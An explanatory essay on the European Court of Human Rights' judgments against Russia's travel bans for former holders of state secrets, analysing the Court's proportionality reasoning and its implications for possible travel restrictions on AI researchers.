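# European Court of Human Rights rulings on travel bans for people who know state secrets, and what they imply for AI researchers

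## The three cases and the Russian law behind them

Between 2006 and 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled three times on Russia's practice of barring people who had handled state secrets from private trips abroad, usually for about five years after they last saw a classified document. Twelve people complained: a rocket designer, an officer from the Baikonur launch site, an air-defence engineer, five other former soldiers and four former members of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Russian government did not claim to the Court that any of them had leaked anything. The Court had to decide whether a state may keep someone in the country because of what that person knows, and each time it found that Russia had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Since 2026 the same question has arisen for researchers who build the most advanced AI models, because China now limits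 their travel abroad.

### The Court and its four questions

The Convention is a treaty among the members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and had 47 member states when the Court decided the last of the three cases. Anyone who believes a member state has violated a Convention right can apply to the Court, normally after trying the national courts first. The Court can find a violation and order the state to pay compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises how the state responds to the judgment.

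The right to leave comes from an addition to the treaty, Protocol No. 4. Article 2 § 2 of the protocol reads: "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." The paragraph after it permits restrictions for a list of purposes, among them national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. So the right has limits, and the Court works through four questions to find out whether a state has stayed within them:

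1. Is there an interference, meaning a state measure that limits the right? Refusing someone the document they need in order to leave is one.
2. Does the measure have a basis in law?
3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim, that is, one of the purposes on the list?
4. Is it "necessary in a democratic society"? The measure must serve its aim and restrict the right no more than the aim requires. The Court also calls this the test of proportionality.

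Once there is an interference, a "no" to any of the other three questions makes it a violation.

In *Case of Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the first of the three cases, the European Court of Human Rights noted that nobody had previously complained to it of a travel ban based only on knowledge of state secrets. Its earlier travel cases had concerned people who had not met their military service obligations, a mentally ill person with no care arranged at the destination, and people involved in criminal or bankruptcy proceedings. The Court applied the same test to Bartik's ban as it had in those cases.

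### A Soviet rule in two Russian statutes

Russia based the bans on two laws. Section 21 of the State Secrets Act of 21 July 1993 requires anyone given access to state secrets to consent to partial and temporary restrictions on their rights. Section 24 lists these rights: the right to travel abroad, which may be restricted for the period set in the work contract; the right to spread information about the secrets; and the right to respect for private life.

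Section 15 of the exit law of 15 August 1996 sets the terms of the travel ban. In the version that the Court examined, the ban applied to people who had had access to information classed as "especially important" or "top secret" and had signed an employment contract that provided for a temporary restriction on leaving Russia. It ran until the date in the contract, but for no more than five years from the date on which the person last handled such information ("last access"). An Interagency Commission for the Protection of State Secrets could extend it to a maximum of ten years.

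The ban is therefore counted from a person's last access to classified material, even if they leave the job later. Aleksandr Ilchenko, a General Staff officer and one of the later applicants, surrendered his classified material on 13 February 2009 and retired on 30 April. His ban ended on 13 February 2014, five years after he surrendered the material.

Russian officials mostly enforced the ban by withholding the travel passport, which Russians need for most foreign countries and which is separate from the identity document they use at home. Mr Bartik's former employer reported on what he knew and recommended a restriction, and the passport office then refused him a travel passport until the restriction ran out. He could complain to a commission and then to the courts.

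The rule came from the Soviet Union. Under a Soviet law of 20 May 1991, citizens could leave only with a travel passport, and officials could refuse one to anybody who knew state secrets. Employers had to tell recruits about the travel restrictions and sign a written contract with them before giving them access to secrets. That law stayed in force in Russia until 19 August 1996, when the exit law replaced it. The practice was older than the 1991 law. In May 1989 Mr Bartik signed an undertaking that informed him of a ban on travel abroad. In it he also promised not to visit embassies or consulates and not to have contact with foreigners without permission. The travel ban was part of a larger system for keeping people with secrets away from foreigners. Other socialist states had such bans too, and most dropped them as they became democracies.

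### Bartik: a rocket designer with a sick father

Arkadiy Bartik was about 22 when he joined the Raduga design agency, a state corporation that developed rocket and space devices, in 1977. He signed undertakings to keep its secrets in 1977, 1989 and 1994, but only the one from 1989 had a clause about foreign travel. According to the government, he led a team and kept top-secret material in a "special briefcase" and a "special notebook" until 14 August 1996, when he handed everything in. Mr Bartik said that he had had almost no access to classified information since 1989. He resigned on 20 August, one day after the new exit law took effect.

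His parents moved to Germany in 1997, and on 24 January of that year he applied for a travel passport to visit his father, who had fallen ill. The 2006 judgment dates the illness to early 1997, while the European Court of Human Rights' earlier admissibility decision, *Bartik v. Russia* (2004), dates it to 1999, but this discrepancy did not affect the outcome.

The passport office refused Mr Bartik a passport on 17 March 1997, in a one-sentence decision that cited a recommendation from Raduga. The complaints commission upheld the ban in February 1998 without giving reasons. The Moscow City Court made only a limited effort to check whether the information was still secret. Other design enterprises had not replied to requests to confirm that some of the material in his workbooks was still sensitive, and the judges relied on a deputy director of Raduga, who testified that the agency's own documents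 had kept their top-secret grade. The court upheld the ban in September 1999, and the Supreme Court agreed in November. The ban ran its full term, to 14 August 2001. Mr Bartik received his passport that October, after twenty-four years of being unable to go abroad, and moved to the United States.

He had applied to the Court in Strasbourg in February 2000. The Convention had taken effect for Russia only on 5 May 1998, after the passport office and the commission had decided against him but before the Russian courts did. In 2004 the Court rejected his complaint that the ban had violated his right to family life, because his parents had lived apart from him for years and he had not shown that they depended on him. That left only his complaint about the right to leave the country. The government then suggested that he no longer had a case because he lived in America. The Court disagreed, since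 no Russian authority had acknowledged a violation or compensated him for one.

### Soltysyak: an officer at Baikonur

Sergey Soltysyak served at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan that Russia rents and administers, from December 1983. From 1986 he had access to top-secret information about rocket test launches, including launch parameters and results. In September 1999 he signed a standard contract in which he accepted a temporary restriction on his rights. According to the government's submissions in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), he last had access on 16 December 2003. He retired in 2004 on reaching the age limit, and the army took away his service travel document and destroyed it.

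His father and brother lived in Kiev, his mother was buried in Ukraine, and he had an aunt and uncle in Riga. He had no travel passport and applied for one in November 2004. In May 2005 he was told that he could not leave Russia until August 2009. He complained to a garrison military court, which rejected his complaint in less than two weeks. The judges reasoned that he had known state secrets, had not been forced to accept access to them, and had received a pay rise for it.

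The end date was wrong even under Russian law. The government acknowledged that five years from 16 December 2003 ended on 16 December 2008, but the notice barred him from leaving Russia until August 2009. Nobody explained the roughly eight extra months.

### Berkovich and Others: ten more applicants

In *Case of Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights joined ten further applications, lodged between 2006 and 2014, into one case.

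Gennadiy Berkovich worked from 1973 until September 2004 for a state bureau that designed air-defence weapons. The bureau sent him to France, China and Greece, twice each, on a travel passport that it kept for him. It held on to the passport after he left the job, and in December 2005 the passport service refused him a new one. He could not leave Russia until 26 February 2009. The Moscow City Court found that he could not have taken his complaint to the Interagency Commission, because the commission had held no hearings since June 2004 and the government had since disbanded it. The judges accepted that the official trips had required him in person and that no colleague who knew fewer secrets could have gone instead. After the ban ended, he visited Egypt, China, Greece, Croatia and Italy.

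The secrets varied widely. Mr Ilchenko had worked in the chief operative department of the General Staff. Aleksandr Yenin, a lawyer who had served in the FSB in Sochi, had apparently seen documents with details of the service's informants, who could be killed if they were exposed. Aleksandr Burnayev, a former FSB investigator in Krasnodar, was kept in Russia until May 2016 because of an investigation file about a theft committed in Russia by a Russian. He had taken a holiday in the United Arab Emirates in 2008, while he still had the job. Mr Ilchenko also challenged the two statutes before Russia's Constitutional Court, which upheld them in 2012 but held that past access alone was not enough to justify a ban.

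| Applicant | Former work | Left | Barred until | Award for distress (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkovich | Air-defence design bureau | Sept 2004 | Feb 2009 | 5,000 |
| Boldyrev | Army | Feb 2007 | Jan 2012 | No claim |
| Ilchenko | Army, General Staff | Apr 2009 | Feb 2014 | 5,000 |
| Litavrin | Army | Oct 2008 | Dec 2011 | 5,000 |
| Lytin | Army | May 2010 | July 2014 | 5,000 |
| Khil | Army | Feb 2009 | Nov 2012 | No claim |
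| Yenin | FSB | June 2011 | July 2015 | 5,000 |
| Garkusha | FSB | Oct 2011 | Oct 2016 | 5,000 |
| Burnayev | FSB | Aug 2012 | May 2016 | 3,538 |
| Samasadkin | FSB | May 2009 | Nov 2012 | 4,000 |

Aleksandr Garkusha's ban lasted more than twice as long as his career in the service, which had begun only in July 2009.

### What the Court decided

There was little doubt that the travel bans interfered with the applicants' right to leave the country, and the government conceded this in both *Soltysyak* and *Berkovich*. In every case the Court accepted that national security could be a legitimate aim.

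The legal basis was more disputed. Mr Bartik argued that he had never signed an employment contract with a travel restriction in it, which section 15 required. The government pointed to the 1989 clause and said Raduga had not drawn up a new contract because the 1996 law had come into force only a day before he left. The Court held in one short paragraph that the ban had a legal basis because both the Soviet and Russian statutes provided for such restrictions. This is generous to Russia, and Mr Bartik's objection deserved a fuller answer. In *Soltysyak*, the Court was stricter about dates and found no legal basis for the months after 16 December 2008. The *Berkovich* applicants objected that their contracts gave only a five-year maximum, so nobody could tell in advance how long a ban would last. The Court left that question to the last stage of the test.

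Apart from the extra months in *Soltysyak*, all three cases depended on the fourth question, whether the bans were necessary in a democratic society. The Court held unanimously in each case that they were not. The judges elected in respect of Russia, Anatoly Kovler in 2006 and 2011 and Dmitry Dedov in 2018, voted with their colleagues.

The Court awarded modest sums. Mr Bartik received the EUR 3,000 he had claimed for distress, plus EUR 1,600 for costs. Mr Soltysyak asked for EUR 5,000 and received EUR 3,000, plus EUR 850 for costs. In 2018 six applicants received EUR 5,000 each, and Mr Burnayev and Mr Samasadkin received the smaller sums they had asked for. Two men, including Igor Boldyrev, who had missed his mother's funeral in Estonia because of the ban, received nothing because they made no claim. The Court also refused to compensate financial losses, including the EUR 21,395 in earnings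 that Mr Yenin said he had lost because he could not represent international clients abroad.

### The Russian rule today

Russia still enforces the ban, although it promised in 1996 to end it. Since amendments took effect on 1 February 2024, people under a ban may leave temporarily for certain reasons, such as the death of a close relative or urgent medical treatment, according to the Novosibirsk prosecutor's office that supervises high-security sites. The general limit is still five years from a person's last access to state secrets, with exceptions set out in the law. A presidential decree of May 2024 also requires people who have access to state secrets to tell the FSB and the foreign intelligence service about any trip abroad at least 30 days in advance, as Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB* (2024).

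The penalties have become much harsher. Under the rules that the Court examined, the twelve men did not get passports, but none of them risked prison. Since July 2022 it has been a crime to knowingly break a ban by leaving Russia, punishable by a fine of 200,000 to 500,000 roubles or up to three years in prison, according to *Причастных к секретам граждан начали судить за несогласованные поездки за рубеж* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. The article describes a woman from Yekaterinburg who left a defence plant in 2025 and may not go abroad until 2030. On holiday in Sochi, she tried to join an excursion to Abkhazia, the neighbouring breakaway region of Georgia, and border guards stopped her. The judge considered her age, health and charity work and fined her 25,000 roubles, well below the legal minimum.

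A trip like hers needs no travel passport. In *Soltysyak* the Russian government argued in its defence that the applicant could still visit Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Belarus on his ordinary identity document. Rossiyskaya Gazeta now warns that a holiday in Belarus can end in court. In October 2026 the Krasnodar regional court fined a former police officer 200,000 roubles for trying to enter Abkhazia while under a ban that lasts until July 2029. *Имевшего доступ к гостайне экс-полицейского оштрафовали за попытку выезда из РФ* (2026), published by the legal news agency RAPSI, reports that he knew about the ban but thought a trip without a travel passport did not break the secrecy rules.

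## What counts as a travel restriction, and which states are bound

Russia enforced its ban mainly by withholding passports, so the Court first had to decide when doing so limits the right to leave the country.

### When a refused document is an interference

In *Bartik*, the European Court of Human Rights held that withholding an identity document is an interference if the person could have used it to go abroad "had he so wished". An applicant therefore does not have to show a ticket or a travel plan. The Court found an interference in the case of Mr Boldyrev, whose mother was dying in Estonia, and also in that of Mr Ilchenko, the General Staff officer, who wanted a passport for rest and recreation and had never used the one the defence ministry obtained for him in 2006.

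A partial block on travel also counts as an interference. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the Russian government argued that Mr Soltysyak could still visit four former Soviet republics. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because he needed a travel passport for virtually everywhere else. The Court's *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025), a survey of the case-law that its staff maintain and that does not bind the judges, treats it as a general rule that letting someone travel only to neighbouring states or within one region is an interference. It cites *Cimpaka Kapeta v. Belgium* (2025), among other cases. According to the Court's *Article 2 of Protocol No. 4*, an online summary of recent cases, Belgium had refused a passport to a man with a terrorism conviction, partly because he might return to Syria. Even a refusal with reasons this strong is an interference,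 and the reasons matter later, when the state has to justify it.

A state can also restrict travel without intending to. In *S.E. v. Serbia* (2023), the law entitled a refugee to a travel document, but the authorities had for years failed to adopt the rules for issuing one. The Court held that this inaction interfered with the right to leave. The right covers only travel to countries that will admit the person, so it gives nobody a claim to a foreign visa.

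In *Magdić v. Croatia* (2022), a man complained about a general pandemic rule that forbade people to leave their home area without authorisation. The Court rejected his complaint because he did not say where or when he had wanted to go. An AI researcher could therefore challenge a personal refusal without having any travel plans, but to challenge a rule for the whole profession, they would have to show how it had affected them.

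### Held passports, approval, reporting and advice

States and employers can also discourage travel without banning it. The case-law is clear on some of these measures but provides almost no guidance on others.

A state employer interferes with a person's right to leave the country if it keeps their passport and refuses to return it. Mr Berkovich's design bureau kept his passport when he left. The FSB's personnel department in Sochi held Mr Yenin's under its regulations and would not return it after he retired. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights counted the loss of these passports as an interference, along with the refusals to issue new ones.

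The answer for a private company is less certain, because the Convention binds states. If a law or an official required an AI company to lock up its employees' passports, the state would very probably be responsible. If the company did so on its own initiative, an employee would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them. The Court has considered that kind of argument about freedom of movement only a few times, and the two examples in the guide come from Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, in circumstances very different from a dispute with an employer.

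**The traveller must obtain approval.** The Court has settled that this counts as a restriction. In *Ivanov v. Ukraine* (2006), a man facing criminal proceedings needed permission to leave his place of residence. The Court held that having to ask each time is incompatible with the idea of freedom of movement, whether or not the authorities grant permission or punish people who leave without it. The guide applies the same principle to leaving a country. An approval rule like the one China now applies to some AI researchers would therefore count as an interference even if officials approved every trip.

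**The traveller only has to report the trip.** The cases differ on whether this counts as a restriction. In *Denizci and Others v. Cyprus* (2001), the Court found an interference where Turkish Cypriots had to report to the police before each crossing to the north of the island, but the police also monitored them closely and restricted their movements in the south. In a 2018 French case, elite athletes had to tell the authorities where they would be for one hour every day so that drug testers could find them. The Court treated that as a matter of privacy and held that Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 did not apply. While he was in the army, Mr Boldyrev told his superior the purpose, dates and means of transport of more than ten visits to his parents, but he did not complain about this, so the Court did not rule on it.

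A simple duty to report, with no power to refuse and no surveillance attached, looks more like the athletes' case, though a long notice period could change that. In *Shioshvili and Others v. Russia* (2016), the authorities interrupted a train journey and made the passengers wait twelve days for a transit visa, and the Court treated this as a restriction on the right to leave. Russia now requires people with access to secrets to give 30 days' notice of a trip. Since they cannot leave sooner without breaking the rule, there is a decent argument that it does more than collect information, but the Court has not ruled on this.

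The guide lists no case in which officials only advised against travel. The nearest decisions suggest that such advice is not an interference. The Court found no interference where people stayed away from a country because they feared arrest on an outstanding warrant, or where a state stopped paying the pensions of people who emigrated. A researcher who can ignore the advice and travel probably has no complaint under this article. The answer is less clear if the researcher would lose their job or security clearance for ignoring it. The pension cases suggest that a financial loss is not enough, but the Court also insists that rights must be "practical and effective", and advice that nobody dares to ignore has much the same effect as a ban.

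### What "in accordance with law" requires

Once there is an interference, the state must show a legal basis for it. In *Soltysyak*, the extra months at the end of the ban had none. Mr Soltysyak had not disputed the government's submissions on the law, but the Court noticed the problem anyway and considered the two periods separately. For the period up to 16 December 2008, it found that the ban was not necessary. It did not need to assess necessity for the months after that date, because a restriction without a legal basis is a violation whatever its purpose.

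A legal basis must also be of a certain quality. People must be able to find the rule and to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, roughly what it will mean for them. Publication meets the first requirement, but an instruction that officials pass on only by telephone probably would not. For the second, the guide takes a checklist from *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017): the law should define whom it covers, what triggers the restriction, which authority decides, what the person must do and for how long.

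The *Berkovich* applicants' complaint about the open-ended five-year maximum concerned the last of these points. Mr Ilchenko's old department, for example, did not set an end date for his ban until October 2010, more than a year after he retired, and he learned the date from a letter that December. The government replied that the Constitutional Court's interpretation had made the law clear enough.

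The Court postponed to the proportionality stage the question of whether a law may set only a maximum duration and leave the rest to officials. At that stage it required a restriction to be justified "throughout its duration", but did not decide the question. The applicants might have lost on this point, since the Court does not demand absolute certainty and a five-year maximum is a time limit of sorts. The question remains open, and it matters for any AI travel rule described as "temporary" without an end date.

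In October 2011, Russia's Supreme Court struck down part of a defence ministry instruction that required civilian staff with access to confidential information to request permission for private trips. The judges held that only a federal law, not a ministry's instruction, could restrict the right to travel, so they did not need to consider whether the permits protected any secrets.

### Which European states are bound

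All members of the Council of Europe are parties to the Convention, but Protocol No. 4 binds only those that have ratified it separately. According to *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the United Kingdom signed in 1963 and Türkiye in 1992, but neither has ratified. Greece and Switzerland are not listed. The other 42 current members are bound. The database still lists Russia without an end date, although Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention itself in September 2022.

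The protocol protects "everyone", including foreigners. A Chinese researcher in Paris can invoke it against France just as a French colleague can. But a French researcher whom China prevents from leaving cannot invoke it, because China is not a party.

The United Kingdom is not bound by Protocol No. 4, which matters for AI researchers because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. People in the four states outside the protocol can still bring a claim under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. In *İletmiş v. Turkey* (2005), the authorities had kept a man's passport for years and prevented him from returning to the country where he lived. The Court found a violation of Article 8 and considered it irrelevant that Turkey had not ratified the protocol. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), it reached a similar result for a man who lived in an Italian enclave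 within Switzerland. Switzerland would not let him cross its territory, which made it hard for him to see his family and friends or get medical care.

Article 8 is a narrower route because the applicant has to show harm to their private life. A researcher in London with a husband in Toronto would have a much better case than one who wanted a week in Lisbon. Article 8 also permits restrictions for "the economic well-being of the country". Protocol No. 4 omits that aim, and according to the guide, its drafting history shows that economic reasons were never meant to justify keeping people in their own country. France therefore could not defend a travel ban by arguing that its AI industry needed the researchers at home, though the United Kingdom could at least try that argument under Article 8. France would have to rely on one of the purposes the protocol lists, most likely national security.

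### The UN Covenant and the comment on state secrets

Outside Europe, the closest equivalent is Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. It guarantees the freedom to leave any country in the same words as Protocol No. 4, whose drafters aligned their text with the Covenant. Restrictions must have a basis in law, be consistent with the other rights in the Covenant, and be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others.

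The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. China signed it in 1998 but had not ratified it by 2025, so China must only avoid defeating the Covenant's object and purpose, a much weaker duty than complying with each article. Neither country lets individuals bring complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant. American and Chinese researchers therefore have no international body comparable to the Strasbourg Court to turn to.

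The Committee explained its reading of Article 12 in General Comment No. 27, which it adopted in November 1999. Two of its paragraphs matter most here:

- Paragraph 14 says that a restriction must be "appropriate to achieve" its protective function, must be the least intrusive measure that could work, and must be proportionate to the interest it protects.
- Paragraph 16 gives an example of a restriction that fails. A state may not stop someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'".

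The word "merely" limits the second statement. The Committee said that a state can restrict the travel of someone who knows secrets only if it has a further reason that concerns the person or the trip.

A general comment does not itself bind states, which neither vote on it nor ratify it. It carries weight because the Committee monitors the Covenant and because courts choose to follow it. The Strasbourg Court has relied on this one more heavily over time. In *Bartik* it took the phrase "protective function" from paragraph 14 and cited paragraph 16 as an opinion that agreed with its own conclusion. In *Soltysyak* it combined the comment with a survey of European practice to identify a "common European and international standard". Because Russia departed from that standard, it had to offer a particularly compelling justification for the ban.

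### Suspending the right in an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention allows a state to suspend the right to leave, or "derogate" from it, in time of war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must notify the Council of Europe, may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must continue to respect its other international obligations. For most European states, those include the Covenant, which has its own rules on emergencies.

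A government cannot use one emergency to pursue an unrelated aim. *Domenjoud v. France* (2024) concerned curfews that the French authorities placed on activists before a climate summit, using the state of emergency declared after the November 2015 terrorist attacks. The Court accepted that the link between an emergency and a measure can be indirect, but it must be strong enough to rule out abuse.

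A government that feared the theft of its most advanced AI models during a war could plausibly derogate temporarily under Article 15. A permanent rule aimed at peacetime competition would be much harder to justify under that article, because rivalry between laboratories or states is not in itself a threat to the life of the nation. Russia did not invoke Article 15 in any of the three cases. It defended its ban as an ordinary restriction in the interests of national security, so it had to show that keeping these men in the country protected the secrets.

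## The missing link between a travel ban and keeping a secret

In *Bartik* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had not shown a link between the travel ban and the protection of state secrets. The court gave its reasons in fewer than 300 words, in paragraph 49 of the judgment, and its later rulings in *Soltysyak* and *Berkovich* also rest mainly on that argument. Both repeat the paragraph almost word for word, and in both cases the court found nothing in the government's submissions to justify a different conclusion.

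### The argument in five steps

1. The ban exists to stop people from disclosing secrets.
2. It did this in Soviet times because the state also controlled letters, emigration and contact with foreigners.
3. Russia has since stopped censoring letters and allowed people to meet foreigners freely.
4. Someone who wants to pass on a secret can therefore do it from home.
5. So keeping that person from travelling privately does not protect the secret.

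The European Court of Human Rights only implied the fourth step in *Bartik*. In *Soltysyak*, it said explicitly that the applicant could have passed on what he knew in many ways that did not require him to go abroad or even meet anyone.

The Court has to decide whether a travel ban protects the secret at all before it weighs the state's interests against the individual's. This is why it did not help Russia to argue in *Soltysyak* that the confidentiality of the information was crucial to the national interest. That may well have been true, but the importance of a secret does not make a ban effective at protecting it. The Court also accepted that a state may sometimes restrict soldiers more than civilians, but it still ruled for Mr Soltysyak because a restriction on a soldier must also serve its purpose.

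### Do the steps hold?

Russia said in *Bartik* that the ban served national security and the state's interests but did not explain how, so the Court looked at why the Soviet authorities had devised it. This was fair, since Russia had offered no other explanation, but it limits the conclusion. The Court held that the ban fails "in so far as" its purpose is to prevent someone from communicating information to foreign nationals. If a state restricts travel for another reason, such as to keep an expert from joining a foreign weapons programme, paragraph 49 does not settle the case.

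The claim that the ban used to work is plausible, but the Court cited no evidence for it. Some secrets got out even under the full set of Soviet controls. David Hoffman's *The Billion Dollar Spy* (2015) recounts how Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, passed thousands of pages of secret documents to the CIA between 1979 and 1985 without leaving the country. The ban may never have worked as well as the Court supposed, which if anything strengthens the Court's conclusion.

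The undertakings Mr Bartik signed support the third step. The one from 1989 required him to ask permission to contact foreigners. The one from 1994 only required him to report private contacts with foreigners and contacts with relatives who lived abroad, and that duty ended when he left Raduga. After that, the undertaking only required him to keep the secrets and report any attempt by outsiders to get them from him. So under its terms he could have had dinner with a foreign rocket engineer in Moscow without telling anyone, while the ban kept him from visiting his sick father in Germany.

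If a travel ban works only alongside censorship and limits on contact with foreigners, it works best in the least free countries, and a government could try to defend one Soviet restriction by bringing back the others. The Court avoided this result by asking what the ban achieves "in a contemporary democratic society". That is enough for cases before the Court, but a state outside its jurisdiction that tightly controls the internet could still argue that its travel ban closes one of the few remaining ways for secrets to get out.

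The fourth step fits the secrets in these cases well. Mr Soltysyak's launch parameters and test results are largely numbers, and the names of the informants whose details Mr Yenin had apparently seen would fit in a text message. The Court pointed out that Mr Bartik had handed in all his classified material before he applied for a passport. Anything he could still give away was in his memory, and he could have dictated it over the telephone. The state may listen to some calls, but it does not approve each one in advance as a censor approves a letter.

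The last step is the weakest, because closing one route may still achieve something even if others remain open. The Court first wrote that once the other controls had gone, the need for the ban became "less obvious", and in the next sentence it concluded that the ban "fails to achieve" its function. Most people would readily accept the first statement, but the second is much stronger.

Most people who have handled secrets will presumably never leak anything, so the ban restricts them without protecting any secret. Someone determined to leak can send an email without leaving the country. The ban therefore protects secrets only if some people would give one away abroad but not at home. The Court in effect assumed that there are no such people, or too few to matter.

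### Who would leak only while abroad?

Russia came closest to answering this in *Soltysyak*. It argued that a state has more trouble protecting its citizens abroad, and that information about military research could reach foreign intelligence services, terrorists or extremists. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as a claim that someone would abduct Mr Soltysyak, and dismissed it as "mere conjecture". No official had assessed the risk to him specifically, because the ban applied to everyone who had had access to state secrets.

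This is a convincing reply to the abduction claim. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone in the Russian administration had considered how likely a kidnapping was in Kiev or Riga, where Mr Soltysyak had family. But the government's argument, as the Court summarised it, covered more than abduction. A foreign intelligence officer could also learn what a retired officer knows by offering him money, paying for a relative's medical treatment or threatening to expose an affair. All of this is easier where Russian counterintelligence cannot watch. The Court did not separately answer this milder and more realistic version of the argument.

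In *Berkovich*, the government again argued that it could not guarantee its citizens' safety abroad. It also cited *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which the European Court of Human Rights had accepted secret surveillance as a response to sophisticated espionage and terrorism. The applicants replied that the government had not connected any of them to such threats. The Court called the safety argument "disingenuous", mainly because Russia had let several of these men travel while they still worked with secrets. It added that citing a string of national security judgments did not make the claim credible.

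This inconsistency is good evidence that the government did not believe its own argument, but weaker evidence on whether a trip makes recruitment easier. A trip probably does make it at least a little easier, since the traveller is alone, far from colleagues and within reach of the foreign state's police. However, a recruiter can also approach someone in Moscow or online, and none of the three judgments contains evidence on how much difference the journey makes.

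How much a travel ban helps to protect a secret must depend on the destination. In *Berkovich*, the Court accepted that limits on travel to areas of military hostilities may be a reasonable precaution, but said they are in no way comparable to a ban on leaving the country. Russia had also claimed that Dutch intelligence staff and soldiers may not visit certain countries, including Iran and Belarus. The Court did not comment on restricting travel to countries because of how their intelligence services behave, rather than because of a war. Such a restriction would at least have a clearer connection to recruitment than a ban that applies equally to every destination.

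Another argument for the ban is probably better, although Russia does not appear to have made it in any of the three cases. A person who discloses a state secret at home risks prison, but abroad they can sell what they know and stay in a country that would not send them back. Some people who would never leak in Moscow might do so there, and the ban stops them from reaching a place where they could leak safely.

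But the prosecution argument only covers people who leave for good. A tourist who sells a secret in Greece and flies home can be prosecuted as easily as someone who sold it in Moscow. Someone who plans to leak a secret can also wait for the ban to end, although the secret may be worth less by then. At the time of the first two rulings, Armenia and Ukraine temporarily restricted permanent emigration by people who had had access to state secrets, but allowed them to make private trips. These laws fit the prosecution argument much better than Russia's did. The Court mentioned them in its survey of European law but did not decide whether they were acceptable.

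### Facts, skills and jobs

The Court's argument is strong against a ban meant to stop someone from disclosing facts, which a person can write down and send without leaving the country. It is weaker if the state wants to stop an expert from teaching foreigners a skill, and weaker still if it wants to stop the expert from taking a job abroad and using that skill there.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. They met in New Mexico, so Fuchs did not have to leave the United States. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on that design in 1949, but the skills needed to build it had not come with the description. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi discuss this case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), and argue that even with a good description,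 recipients must redo much of the work. The four-year gap does not cleanly measure the missing skill, however, because the Soviet programme also had to produce the plutonium.

The description left out tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words and learn mainly by working with someone who already has it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers from the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that designing a weapon required judgement as well as theory and computer models, and that newcomers developed this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues. The sociologists concluded that a country that stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough could lose part of its ability to build them, even if it kept the documents.

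Harry Collins, also a sociologist, found the same thing in a much less secret field. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser developed at a Canadian defence laboratory. None of them built a working laser using only written sources or advice from people who had not built one. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, but some groups with such contact still failed. The groups often did not know which details mattered, and neither did the people advising them.

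A later study by Collins, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), describes physicists in Moscow who measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it in motion. Western groups could not reproduce their values for about twenty years. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working with the Moscow experimenters in person. Part of the skill lay in small things like greasing the thread from which the crystal hung.

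These studies weaken the Court's fourth step. If the valuable part of what a person knows is a skill, they cannot easily send it from home. An engineer who could email a launch parameter in a minute might need months beside a foreign colleague to pass on a feel for why launches fail. But the laser and sapphire studies predate modern video calls and screen-sharing, which may have made some skills easier to teach at a distance, especially for work done on a computer.

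But the same evidence makes a ban on short private trips seem even less useful. If a laboratory of physicists can fail to copy a laser after visits and telephone calls, a retired officer is not going to teach rocket testing during a two-week holiday. Teaching a difficult skill takes long or repeated contact, and either the teacher or the student can travel. The Russian ban covered even a weekend in Riga, but a foreign student could have come to Moscow for a year of lessons, because Russia no longer barred people like Mr Bartik from meeting foreigners. A state worried about teaching would have reason to look at long stays and regular collaborations, both at home and abroad.

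The Court's argument is weakest when the expert wants to take a job abroad. An engineer who joins a foreign weapons programme brings both facts and skills, including some they could not have explained in advance, and applies them to problems that had not come up when they left. Some of that work can be done from home, especially writing software, but a government can regulate work on its own territory in ways that it cannot once the person has left. A travel ban therefore does have a real connection to this danger. Paragraph 49 does not address it, because the Court was considering private visits and the passing of information to foreigners.

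Russia's ban might still have failed if the government had described it as a rule about jobs. The ban applied whatever a person meant to do abroad, so it stopped Mr Boldyrev from attending his mother's funeral just as it would have stopped him from joining a foreign army. A state would also have to explain why the new job threatens national security. Losing a talented engineer hurts a country but does not in itself reveal secrets, and economic reasons do not count under Protocol No. 4. The security argument would have been serious if Mr Bartik had gone to the United States to design missiles, but not if he had gone to design washing machines, because Russia would have lost no secrets.

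### How well does a security measure have to work?

Even for simple facts, the objection remains that a travel ban can help protect a secret without preventing every disclosure. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how effective the Court requires a measure to be. Legal scholars call this part of proportionality the suitability test.

Jing (2023), in *The ECtHR's suitability test in national security cases*, argues that the Court applies the suitability test strictly in some cases and leniently in others. It is strict when a state restricts rights that the judges see as essential to pluralism, for example by banning political speech or dissolving a party. The state must then show a real danger to national security and a measure that is highly effective against it. In most other national security cases, the Court usually accepts the government's view of the danger, and a measure fails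 only if it is manifestly ineffective. Jing puts travel bans on people who know secrets in this lenient category. *National security and European case-law* (2013), a survey by the Court's research staff that does not bind the judges, fits this general picture. It describes states' discretion in this area as possibly "large".

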